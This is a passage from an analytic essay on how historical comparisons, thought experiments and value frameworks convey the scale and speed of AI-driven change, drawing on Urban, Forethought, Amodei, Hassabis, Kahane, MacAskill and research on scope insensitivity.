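The man then goes home and tries the same thing on someone from 1500, another 250 years back. That visitor learns some surprising physics and has to redraw his map of the world, but he survives. For the shock to kill his visitor, the man has to go back to about 12,000 BC and bring a hunter-gatherer to a world of cities, towering churches and ocean-going ships. The hunter-gatherer would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone who had never encountered fire or language, though for fire the figure is probably at least 400,000. In the text that Gizmodo Australia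 reprinted, Urban calls each of these intervals a "Die Progress Unit". The unit shrinks from over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers to about 12,000 years after the agricultural revolution and only a couple of hundred after the Industrial Revolution.

Most comparisons with the past name an event and claim that AI will match its size. Urban instead fixes the amount of change, at enough for a visitor from the past to die of the shock, and asks how long the world took to change that much. The answer is a length of time, so the story conveys pace without any economics.

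The deaths in the story are guesses, and there are only three intervals to compare. The story also favours changes that are easy to see. A man from 1750 would notice cars within a minute but might need weeks to notice that hardly any children die.

Urban extended the series with forecasts from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil held that the world made as much progress between 2000 and 2014 as in the entire twentieth century, and that it would make as much again by 2021. A couple of decades later, it would make that much progress several times a year. These figures roughly fit a pace that doubles every ten years. If Kurzweil was right, Urban wrote, people might be as amazed by 2030 as the man from 1750 was by 2015. In late 2026, a visitor from 2015 would be astonished by a conversation with a chatbot but would still recognise the streets, kitchens and aeroplanes. With four years left, the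 forecast looks unlikely to come true in the form Urban gave it.

Urban also claimed that life changed more in the thirty years to 2015 than in the thirty years before. He imagined a remake of *Back to the Future* in which a modern teenager, sent back to 1985, finds no internet or mobile phones and is more lost than the original hero was in 1955. That may be true of teenagers, but it is doubtful as a claim about progress in general, since economic growth has fallen behind its long-term trend over the last half-century.

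The story is also difficult to apply to AI because the man from 1750 is shocked by skipping the years in between, whereas people who live through a change adapt as they go. Even if twenty years did contain as much change as the previous 265, nobody who lived through all twenty would feel the same shock.

### Roser's spiral and the human lifetime

Roser conveys the speed of change by measuring it against the life of one person. His *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) charts the history of technology as a spiral that starts with the first stone tools 3.4 million years ago. Each turn covers 200,000 years, and twelve turns go by before anyone controls fire. Roser had to unroll the spiral to fit in the last 12,000 years, and to stretch the line again from 1800. At the spiral's scale, all the time since farming began would take up about 22 degrees of a turn, and the time since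 1800 less than half a degree.

Changing the scale twice makes room for the inventions but hides some of the acceleration from readers who compare distances on the page. A human lifetime shows the speed of change more plainly. For most of history, people grew old with the technologies they had known as children. But the Wright brothers first flew in 1903 and astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later, so many people were alive for both.

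Roser suggests that if AI helps to drive invention, change that now takes decades might happen in a year or less. His timeline makes it easier to believe that a great deal can change within a lifetime. Whether that much could change within a year depends entirely on what AI can contribute to research, and the history of flight is no evidence about that.

### A century of biology in ten years

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expressed the speed of change in years of progress. He predicted that AI would let biologists achieve in five to ten years what would otherwise have taken them 50 to 100. He called this the "compressed 21st century", in a passage that the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes. The prediction is about biology and medicine, although the name sounds broader.

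Amodei was open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both views can be right if progress has to start slowly, even though 1,000 years in ten is an average of 100 a year. Progress might start slowly, for instance, because experiments take time and each one has to wait for the results of the last.

Amodei's compressed century begins only once "powerful AI" exists, so it is a claim about pace and leaves the date open. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further off. He also asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. That image conveys why progress might be fast, but readers still need the ten-to-one ratio to know how fast.

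### The twentieth century at ten times the speed

The research group Forethought worked out such a ratio in much more detail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which everything that happened between 1925 and 2025, from penicillin and computers to decolonisation and the spread of fascism, happens in the ten years after 1925. The table shows some of its examples beside the real dates.

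| Event | When it happened | In the compressed century |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | 1931 | Late 1925 |
| From the discovery of nuclear fission to the first bomb test | 1938 to 1945 | About 200 days, ending in early 1927 |
| Second World War | 1939 to 1945 | About 7 months |
| Founding of the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union | 1945 to the early 1950s | Less than 8 months |
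| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days in 1962 | 31 hours in late 1928 |
| First Moon landing | 1969 | Mid-1929 |

In this version of history, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do so. Forethought quotes Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations and believed that deciding within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

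If events had moved ten times as fast, institutions would have had as little time as individuals to adapt. Calvin Coolidge, whose full term as US president ran from 1925 to 1929, would have been in office for the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and would have left shortly before the Moon landing. Governments took 23 years after Hiroshima to open the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and to keep up they would have had to do it in a little over two.

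If everything ran ten times faster, including people's thinking, only the dates would change. Forethought therefore also imagines technology advancing as it did, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. This is closer to what it expects from AI, which would speed up research while people still learned, argued and voted at the old pace and parliaments kept to their usual schedules.

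The Cuban missile crisis example is the most vivid part but probably the weakest. Faster technological progress would bring new weapons, and so perhaps new crises, more often. It wouldn't obviously shorten each crisis to a tenth of its length, because the real one lasted 13 days partly because of factors such as the speed of ships. The version with short waking hours is more accurate, though less vivid.

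Forethought concludes that people should prepare in advance for decisions they would otherwise have to rush, such as who may control the most powerful AI, what rights digital minds should have and who owns resources in space. It expects advanced AI to help with some of these decisions, but others will come up before AI is good enough to help. It does not mean to imply that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress.

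### Is a century in a decade likely?

Forethought argues that the next hundred years of technological progress will probably happen within ten. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI could supply has been growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people, total effort would grow at something like AI's rate. Ten times the progress needs far more than ten times the effort, because each new discovery tends to take more work than the last and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. In Forethought's model, total effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, and in its conservative scenario AI's effort grows ten-million-fold.

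Forethought accepts that research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that nobody can hurry, so it raises the required increase to 10,000-fold, which its scenario still easily meets. It adds that with so much thinking available, researchers could design every experiment extremely well and replace some with simulations. It also points out that the overall pace is an average, so enough progress in mathematics and computer science could add up to a century's worth in total, even if there were none in medicine or particle physics.

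This last reply weakens the thought experiment. The compressed twentieth century is alarming because of its bombs, wars and new states. A decade with a hundred years of progress in mathematics and none in medicine might count as a century's worth by some average, but it would feel nothing like 1925 to 2025 speeded up. Forethought and Amodei also describe different kinds of progress. Forethought names drug development as a field where progress would be less explosive, while Amodei's prediction centres on medicine.

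### "Ten times faster"

Hassabis, who claimed that AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, also told the *Guardian* that the change would be "maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse reported in August 2025. If the Industrial Revolution took 100 to 150 years, AI would bring ten times as much change in 10 to 15 years, which is an average rate a hundred times as high.

Hassabis has since made clear that "faster" means the change would take less time. In a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he described it as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century". "Faster" could otherwise have meant more change per year, in which case a revolution ten times as big at ten times the rate would take as long as the original.

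He has never specified what would be ten times bigger, but the implied growth rate doesn't depend much on the choice. British output per person rose 29% between 1760 and 1831. A rise ten times as large in a tenth of the time would mean growth of about 21% a year for seven years. Worldwide, output per person rose roughly fifteenfold over the last two centuries, and a 150-fold rise in twenty years would mean growth of about 28% a year. Both rates are within Cotra's range of 20% to 30%, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy today.

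Lichtenberg (2026) reported in February that Hassabis expected a turbulent transition of about a decade before an age of "radical abundance". In June, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he repeated his figures of ten times for both size and speed. He also said that people would look back in ten years and see that they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". Like Amodei, he counts the years from a future event, in his case AGI. He told the podcast there was a very good chance of AGI within five years.

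### The pace of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the pace of change depends mainly on people. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to be large and to take decades.

Writers convey speed by dividing the spread of a technology into stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. Language models are the invention. An AI code editor is an innovation, a product that makes the invention useful. In early adoption, individuals use it to make simple apps. Adaptation comes last, when whole industries reorganise, and might mean software tailored extremely closely to each user. Better models speed up only the invention, and Narayanan stresses the wide gap between models and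 useful products. His slides report that about 40% of American adults used AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimate is from the early years of chatbots, and the share has surely risen since, but it shows how "40% have adopted it" can exaggerate how much people use AI.

The main historical example is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one big central engine, and O'Reilly relates that early attempts to electrify them brought little advantage because owners mostly replaced the engine with one big motor. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit, which took about forty years. Cheaper or better motors would not have shortened that time very much.

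The journalist Derek Thompson noted that in the middle of 2026, three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, growth in the United States was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. These facts seemed to fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they are weak evidence against Amodei, Hassabis or Forethought, who all expect the great acceleration only after AI matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, and so would also have predicted unremarkable statistics for 2026.

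The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of redesigning the factory around itself, which electric motors could not do. Forethought goes further and imagines robots that build factories, power plants and more robots, so that expansion no longer depends on human workers. Forethought still expects a fairly gradual start, because people would have to build the first robots.

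Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Forethought that institutions change slowly and that AI won't change this much. They infer that AI's effects will be slow, whereas Forethought infers that the effects will overwhelm institutions. Who is right depends on whether a given use of AI has to wait for permission or reorganisation. A new drug needs approval, and a hospital has to retrain its staff. But an AI company can use its own models for research the day they are ready, and someone who wants to attack a computer network doesn't have to wait either. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument for gradual effects in most of the economy, but a weak one for AI research and some dangerous uses.

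Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that slow change can still be unpredictable. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

### Harari's two hundred years

The historian Yuval Noah Harari used a much longer timescale at Davos in January 2026. Briefly's *'Sapiens' author warns AI's real timeline is 200 years* reported that he said people there mean about two years when they talk about the long term, but "When I mean long term, I think 200 years." He compared the present with the early Industrial Revolution, when engineers could test a steam engine for accidents but could not test in a laboratory what it would do to politics and culture. Even if all development stopped now, he thought, nobody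 could know what effects the AI systems of the last year or two would have, and he compared them to a stone that has only just touched the water. Antena 3's *Yuval Harari spune că adevăratul orizont al AI este de 200 de* reported that he worried most that very powerful people were thinking about their next quarterly results.

Harari still expects AI to change things quickly. In another session at the same meeting, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told leaders that in ten years it would be too late to decide whether AI should act as a legal person in markets and courts. By then, perhaps no human at Davos would understand the financial system. He made the same point to *The Economist*, in an interview carried by Hindustan Times as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*. He said that finance controls the lives of cows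 and chickens without their knowing it exists, and that he expected humans to be in the same position in ten years.

His more recent estimates are a little less precise. In October 2026 he spoke of "10 or 20 years", according to Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*. *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură* reports that he gave five, ten or twenty years in a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, released on 18 November.

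Harari's 200 years and Hassabis's decade are compatible, because Hassabis is estimating how long the main transition will take and Harari how long its consequences will keep appearing. Steam power, for example, had transformed British industry long before anyone could detect its effect on the climate. A fair objection is that consequences never really end (those of farming haven't), which makes Harari's 200 years more a reminder to look further ahead than an estimate.

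Some consequences take a minimum amount of time to emerge, however fast the technology moves. Harari ended his Davos session by describing children who may, from their first day, interact more with AI than with people. He called this the biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history. Those children will be old in about 2100, and until then nobody can know how a whole life that began that way turns out.

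## Is the size of a change a measure of its importance?

In February 1925, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey told a discussion society that he attached little importance to physical size. "The stars may be large but they cannot think or love," he said, and he took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone. The society was the Apostles, according to the preface to his *Philosophical Papers* (1990). In extracts from the talk in *J.M. Keynes' Anthology of Frank Ramsey's Notes* (Wittgenstein's Logic of Language), Ramsey says he would call an account of his outlook "What I feel" rather than "What I believe", and that nobody can really quarrel with another person's feelings.

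In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane gives some of the arguments that Ramsey left out. Pain is just as bad for a tiny Lilliputian as for Gulliver. Bertrand Russell remarked that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus, and this doesn't make Newton less valuable. Large things impress people more, and a cathedral is a greater achievement than a model of one, but neither fact makes size valuable in itself.

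People who call the Industrial Revolution big, however, mean that it affected many people deeply, not that it took up a lot of space. Kahane agrees that numbers can matter where physical size doesn't. A person crying out in pain matters as much in a vast empty hall as in a closet, but if the hall is full of other people in pain, each can expect only a small part of anyone's attention. Ramsey's remark therefore leaves open whether the size of a change's *effects* measures its importance.

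### Important compared with what?

Kahane uses the example of a stain on your suit to separate value from importance. The stain is slightly bad whatever else is going on, but it doesn't deserve your attention while you are witnessing a tragedy.

His later paper, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, uses the distinction to define importance. A thing's importance in a given domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value in that domain, compared with the other things in it. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, as happiness does, rather than as a means to something else. An event can be important without having much intrinsic value of its own. The death of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was bad in itself, but nearly all its historical importance comes from the upheaval it caused.

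The definition makes importance relative to a domain because the same thing can matter a great deal in one domain and very little in another. Offending a client with a slip of the tongue may ruin a career without making the news. Comparisons between AI and the past usually don't state the domain. Electricity is central to the history of industry but a detail in the history of life on Earth, so a speaker who goes from comparing AI with electricity to comparing it with the origin of humans changes the domain as well as the size of the claim.

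How important something is also depends on how important other things are. Kahane points out that the playwright Ben Jonson would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had been the same. Similarly, if AI turns out as Pichai expects, electricity will become less important in the history of technology, even though it did just as much. Kahane applies the same reasoning to humanity. If nothing beyond the Earth has value, what happens here determines whether the whole universe is good or bad, but if the universe is full of intelligent life, the same events hardly matter on the cosmic scale.

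A ranking of this kind leaves the absolute amount unknown. The philosopher David Benatar objected that humans could be the most valuable beings in the universe without being very valuable. He compared this to the bowhead whale, whose lifespan of perhaps two centuries would be short by cosmic standards even if no creature in the universe lived longer. Kahane accepts this point about value but replies that importance is comparative. Calling a change the most important so far is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds.

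*On Keeping Things in Proportion* (2019) explores a similar view, which it calls Proportionalism. On this view, how much it is fitting to care about something depends on its share of the world's total value. This suits a historian who has a fixed number of pages to divide among events, but it is a poor guide for anyone deciding what to do. Suppose astronomers discovered billions of flourishing people on another planet. A famine on Earth would then involve a smaller share of the world's total value, but the case for sending food would be just as strong. Someone making a decision needs to know how much difference a change makes, and they can't learn that from its rank among other changes.

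### Large effects that don't matter

Kahane imagines a device, the "orbit turner", that lets people change the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies that have no life and never could. Its effects would be vast, but nobody would be better or worse off. He thinks its owners would feel proud for a moment, then see that they had become no more important. If pushing one rock up a hill forever is pointless, so is pushing billions of them across the universe.

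N. Hughes had argued that people feel insignificant because they lack causal power, and would feel rather pleased with themselves if they could change the course of the universe to suit their purposes. Kahane replies that those purposes would include things like settling distant planets, so Hughes's example contains value as well as power. The orbit turner has power without that value, so the power is no longer appealing.

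This is convincing, and it counts against some common measures of historical change. Two of the six that Muehlhauser used to chart the Industrial Revolution were energy capture and war-making capacity. A country could double its energy use by heating empty buildings. Output per person is a better measure, because people mostly pay for things they want, but it includes both cigarettes and lung cancer treatment. Life expectancy comes closest to something people value for its own sake.

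Some philosophers hold that large effects are necessary for importance, even if they aren't sufficient. Robert Nozick thought that a valuable thing without impact couldn't be important. Kahane rejects this too. A short period of extraordinary suffering at the end of a pleasant life makes the whole life much worse, even though it changes nothing that came before. He thinks it would likewise matter immensely whether humanity's last decade was peaceful or agonising.

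Kahane's literary example is weaker. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his manuscripts, and Kahane argues that they would still have been important if Brod had obeyed. Many people would say that the manuscripts would then have been great but not important, because nobody would have read them.

Such exceptions are rare. Most things that make a great difference to value do so through their effects, and how far those effects must reach depends on who is there to be affected. Kahane notes that the mayor of New York City is more important than the governor of Alaska, whose state is far larger but has fewer than a tenth as many people.

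### What history teachers count

Teachers have to be practical about importance because they can't teach everything. Phillips (2002), in *Historical significance: the forgotten key element*, an article for history teachers in Britain, recommends five criteria that Geoffrey Partington had published in 1980:

- *Importance* is how much the event mattered to people living at the time.
- *Profundity* is how deeply it affected people's lives.
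- *Quantity* is how many lives it affected.
- *Durability* is how long it affected them.
- *Relevance* is how much it adds to an understanding of present life.

Profundity, quantity and durability together come close to what people mean by the size of a change. The other two criteria are less closely tied to size. People can misjudge the size of a change they are living through, as Adam Smith did when he expected growth to stop. Relevance depends on what happens later. Covid-19 made the 1918 influenza pandemic much more relevant in 2020 without changing its death toll.

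That pandemic also shows how little public memory depends on size. By Muehlhauser's estimates, it killed about four times as many people as the First World War. Britain has over 60,000 monuments to its war dead, according to the cards that Phillips and his colleagues made for a lesson on the war, but hardly any to the victims of influenza. In the lesson, pupils considered why people called the war "Great", with the help of the acronym GREAT: groundbreaking, remembered by all, events that were far reaching, affected the future, terrifying. Being remembered is one of the five criteria, so the monuments count towards the war's significance. The war probably deserves to rank above the pandemic anyway, since the cards also connect it with the Russian Revolution, the redrawing of Europe's borders and the rise of Hitler. A death toll doesn't reflect these effects, so it is a poor measure of an event's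 size as well as its significance.

Other lists put even less weight on size. ORT's *Criteria of significance* gives several criteria by the history educator Christine Counsell, including whether an event reveals something about another aspect of the past and whether it is "resonant", meaning that people like to make analogies with it. By that test, comparisons with AI make the Industrial Revolution a little more significant. LaGrange College's *Unit 14 Why Does it Matter* lists ten criteria, of which only quantity, profundity, durability and perhaps "results" relate to size. Lumen Learning starts its list with novelty and notes that historians don't always agree on what significance is. The Historical Association's *The Personal Study Dealing With Significance* recommends a set of questions called the "5 Rs" as a starting point, but warns students not to use it as a tick-box exercise.

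These lists are meant to help people choose what to study, and an event may be worth studying because it is revealing, even if it affected few people. The lists are less useful for choosing what to do, partly because none of them includes whether the event would have happened anyway. Phillips did raise this question in a lesson on the Industrial Revolution. Pupils had to justify placing pictures under headings such as population, inventors, transport and empire, then speculate about how history would have gone if one of these had been missing.

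### Would it have happened anyway?

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, built that question into a formula. William MacAskill had used the three ideas in his book *What We Owe the Future* to think about which events shape the long run. The formula applies to an event and to some feature of the world that the event creates or prolongs:

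- *Significance* is the extra value due to the event, divided by the extra time that the feature lasts because of it.
- *Persistence* is the total time that the feature lasts, given the event.
- *Contingency* is the extra time divided by the total time. It equals 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long it lasts.

Multiplying them gives the difference that the event makes:

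extra value = significance × persistence × contingency

In their example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. The world has the feature in all four periods if the event happens, but only in the second and third if it doesn't. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 9/2, the average value of the two extra periods. The product is 9, which is also the sum of the values in those two periods, 1 and 8.

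The definitions work best when an event mainly makes something last longer. If the event improves a feature without prolonging it, the extra time is zero, so calculating significance would require dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues therefore also offer a version in which significance is the feature's average value over its whole duration and contingency is the share of its total value due to the event. In the same example, this gives 15/4 × 4 × 9/15 = 9, as before.

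Contingency can overturn a ranking by size. Suppose a parliament in 1830 has time to pass only one of two bills. One would start a national railway two years before private companies would have built it. The other would limit children's working hours in factories 60 years earlier than would otherwise happen. The railway and the limits would each last until 1980. The values in the table are invented.

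| | Railway bill | Factory bill |
|---|---|---|
| Value per year | 1,000 | 50 |
| Persistence | 150 years | 150 years |
| Total value | 150,000 | 7,500 |
| Years due to the bill | 2 | 60 |
| Contingency | 0.013 | 0.4 |
| Difference the bill makes | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The railway is twenty times as large a change as the factory bill, but the bill makes one and a half times as much difference. A historian could still be right to give the railway the longer chapter.

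The result depends heavily on how much longer the companies would have taken to build the railway, which nobody can observe. If it was more than three years, parliament should have chosen the railway bill. People can sometimes estimate contingency from history, though. It was probably low for any one group of early farmers, since others took up farming independently.

When a change's effects are uncertain, multiplying its average duration by its average yearly value can also misstate its expected value. Suppose a new institution is equally likely to last 10 years and do 1 unit of good a year, or to last 100 years and do 9 units a year, and that it wouldn't exist otherwise. Its expected value is the average of 10 and 900, or 455. Multiplying the average duration of 55 years by the average rate of 5 units gives only 275, because the version that lasts longer also does more good each year. MacAskill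 and colleagues avoid this error by defining significance as expected extra value divided by expected extra time, which here is about 8.3 units a year instead of 5.

### Large in which direction?

Kahane's examples of important people include both Hitler and the Buddha, so a person can be important in his sense without being good. (*Importance, Fame, And Death* treats importance as a personal good only under further conditions, and links the kind that satisfies people's wish to matter with positive impact.) Similarly, someone can claim that AI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution without taking a position on whether anyone should welcome it.

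Most large changes are good for some people and bad for others. Phillips's cards on the First World War record that more than ten million people died, that British women over 30 got the vote, and that new businesses grew rich supplying the armies. Cheap cotton cloth benefited nearly everyone who bought it, but it ruined hand weavers, and enslaved people in America picked much of the cotton.

This creates a problem for Kahane's definition, which is based on the difference that something makes to overall value, the balance of good and bad. If the benefits and harms of the Industrial Revolution had cancelled out exactly, it would have had no importance at all by this definition, which can't be right. Adding up the good and the bad separately would avoid the problem. It would also be more informative, because the people who gain from a change are often not the people who lose.

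People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a change was for the better. Farming supported many more people than foraging did, but in worse health. Kahane notes that the value of a whole may be the sum of the value in it or, on some views, the average. If early farmers' lives were worth living but worse than foragers' lives, farming raised the world's total value but lowered the average.

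In *What History Should We Teach*, Partington (1980) proposed that history teaching consider the direction of change, judging events partly by their effect on rationality, human control over nature, personal autonomy, equality of consideration between persons, and personal security. These criteria can conflict. Factories greatly increased people's control over nature but subjected millions of workers to fixed hours and close supervision.

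Silver made a chart for *On the Edge* showing how good or bad AI's effects might be at different levels of the Technological Richter Scale. At level 10, the outcomes are either very good or very bad, with even odds. Mowshowitz agreed that a 10 would be one or the other, but thought a very bad outcome was more likely. He expected competition to push people into handing more and more control to increasingly ruthless AI systems, even if developers had learned to make AI do what they want. He also acknowledged that much of the remaining hope came from the chance that he was thinking about the problem wrongly.

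He was more optimistic than Silver about the lower levels of the scale. He put the chance of an extraordinarily good outcome above 70% if AI stayed at level 8, and the chance of a substantially good one above 90% at level 7. But both men expect a larger change to be more dangerous.

When a change could turn out well or badly, the larger it is, the more valuable it is to influence the outcome. Suppose a level 10 change is equally likely to be worth plus 1,000 or minus 1,000. Its expected value is zero, the same as no change at all, so its size alone is no reason to hasten or stop it. But raising the chance of the good outcome by one percentage point would add 20 units of expected value. If the stakes were plus or minus 10, the same improvement would add only 0.2.

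### Size as a first guide

Much of the case for starting with size is that events may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, so even rough estimates can be informative, as MacAskill and colleagues point out. Size also matters because a decision can't do more good through a change than the whole change is worth, unless the alternative would have been harmful. For example, the people who chose the colour of railway carriages may have had complete control over it, but they still couldn't have accomplished much.

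The best reply to the objection that big changes are inevitable is that they also involve smaller choices. The factory bill was worth passing only because there were factories. Someone in 1800 who knew only that industry would be enormous could have guessed that the rules about who worked in it, on what terms, and who owned the machines would matter a great deal. Some of those rules were much easier to change than the spread of steam power.

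The case against measuring importance by size rests mainly on contingency, which can also vary by orders of magnitude. Contingency was 30 times as high for the factory bill as for the railway bill. It is probably lower on average for larger changes, because a transition with many causes rarely depends on one person or one law. A list that ranks changes by size alone could therefore put those that are hardest to alter at the top.

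Comparing AI with the origin of humans may also encourage people to neglect problems that look small on that scale, even if the comparison is accurate. According to Kahane, things lose significance as the context broadens, so a tragedy can fill pages of the *Didcot Gazette* but not get a word in the annals of England. A history that starts with the first apes to walk upright wouldn't mention a decade of mass unemployment. But the unemployment would still be a disaster for the people living through it, and governments could do something about it.

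The size of a change is much more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to do. Karnofsky used historical comparisons to identify AI as a cause with unusually high stakes. He was also the first to propose a framework for choosing among problems in which importance, or scale, is only one of three factors. The others are tractability (how easy it is to make progress) and neglectedness (how little work others are already doing). A problem's importance can be fully offset by the number of people already working on it. If each doubling of the total work on a problem brings the same amount of progress, one more person contributes a tenth as much when ten times as many people are already working on it. So if one problem is ten times as important as another and equally tractable, but has ten times as many people on it, the next person would do no more good by choosing it.

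## Do people grasp the size of a change from a comparison with the distant past?

A speaker who says that AI will be as big as the rise of farming assumes that the audience has some idea how big that was, and usually also that people who grasped this would take AI more seriously. Researchers have tested assumptions like these many times, but mostly on other subjects, such as birds, budgets and dinosaurs, so applying their results to AI takes some inference.

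### Birds in oil ponds

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the government to estimate the damage partly by contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people how much they would pay for something with no market price, such as the survival of seabirds they will never see. The company hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to find out how accurate such surveys are.

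*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey of 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaires were about migrating waterfowl that were dying after landing in ponds of waste oil, and a new regulation that would require covers on the ponds. Some shoppers read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The three groups offered to pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in each group.

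This is the best-known example of scope insensitivity, the finding that people's concern or willingness to pay often rises little when a problem becomes many times larger. The team acknowledged that the small rise at 200,000 birds might have become statistically significant with at least twice as many respondents, but it would still have been small. Their preferred model put average willingness to pay at $59, $59 and $71, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by about a fifth.

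In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the economist Richard Carson blamed the survey, arguing that people who fill in a form at a shopping mall have little reason to read it closely. He listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued larger and smaller versions of something, from wetlands in Kentucky to waiting times in Britain's National Health Service, and the amounts they would pay differed by a statistically significant margin. He conceded that the bird study probably supports insensitivity to scope, if one accepts evidence from a quick mall survey.

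Carson's list shows that people do not always ignore scope. But his test was only whether people pay more for more, not how much more they should pay. In one study on the list, people offered an average of $28.54 to protect a single wilderness area and $78.90 to protect 57 areas with about ten times the land. Carson also reanalysed the bird data without the most extreme answers and found that payments rose significantly with the share of birds saved. However, the line he fitted starts at $47 and rises by only about $17 between saving almost none of the population and saving 2% of it.

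Payments need not rise in strict proportion to the quantity, because people have limited money and the fiftieth wilderness area may well matter less to them than the first. Economists still disagree about how large an increase a good survey should show. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, disputed the criteria that Desvousges and two co-authors had proposed four years earlier. It seems that people usually notice when a quantity is larger, but that their concern grows much more slowly than the quantity does. If the same holds for historical comparisons, an audience that hears "as big as the rise of humans" will be a little more impressed than one that hears "as big as electricity", but by much less than the speaker intends.

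Carson also mentions a study of horse farms in Kentucky, in which people valued a plan to preserve all of the farms *less* than a plan to preserve 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save every farm. Listeners may likewise disbelieve a comparison of AI with the origin of humans, and discount it so heavily that a comparison with the internet would have worried them more.

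### One quantity at a time

Each shopper in Atlanta saw only one number, and few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of ducks. Christopher Hsee, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, showed why this matters in a study published in 1996. He asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. Students who saw both offered $27 for the larger and $19 for the smaller. Students who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

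Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge alone. Hardly anyone knows how many entries a music dictionary should have, so people who see only one dictionary base their price on its cover, because a torn cover is obviously bad. They can judge the number of entries once they have a second dictionary to compare. The bird questionnaires may have worked in the same way, since a duck dying in oil is easy to picture and the picture was the same in all three versions.

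This fits another of Carson's observations. When researchers ask the *same* person to value several sizes of something, the person almost always offers more for the larger ones. Critics reply that people are only trying to look consistent and would offer more for whichever option seemed bigger. Carson's counterexample is a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which respondents evidently thought about what each change would do. Asked to value three successive rises in the water level, they valued the second more than the first but the third much less than either, because it would have toppled many of the mineral towers that the lake is famous for.

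Hsee's result is the best argument for using reference points. Someone who hears only that AI might raise the growth of world output to 20% or 30% a year is in the same position as a student who saw only one dictionary. Adding that world output now grows at roughly 3% a year makes the number meaningful. The Industrial Revolution can also serve as a reference point, but only for a listener who already knows roughly what it did. Hsee told his students how many entries each dictionary had, whereas "as big as the rise of farming" contains no figure for either change, so the listener has to remember how big the rise of farming was.

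### A million on a piece of string

Even listeners who are given figures may misjudge them. In 2013, the psychologist David Landy and his colleagues Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin published experiments in which adults marked where numbers belonged on a line from a thousand to a billion. Many people put a million near the middle, although it belongs almost at the left-hand end because a billion is a thousand millions.

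Reports differ on how many people made this mistake. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* (Guay, Chandler and colleagues, 2016), which Landy co-wrote, gives 40%. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* gives about 35%, and notes that about half of the participants did pretty well and that the samples were fairly small. By either figure, a large minority of adults make the mistake. They seem to treat "thousand, million, billion" as evenly spaced steps, but they place numbers quite sensibly within each step.

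Guay and colleagues tried to correct the error with 52 students in an American government course. They gave each student in one group a five-foot piece of string and said that a billion bacteria would fit along it side by side. The students coloured the part they thought a million bacteria would cover. The correct band is about a millimetre and a half wide, but on average they coloured nearly 10% of the string, about a hundred times too much. The instructor then asked whether 500 of their coloured bands would fit on half the string. Finally, the instructor pulled an 83-foot string into the room to show the width of a million human hairs, and said that a billion hairs would stretch for 16 miles.

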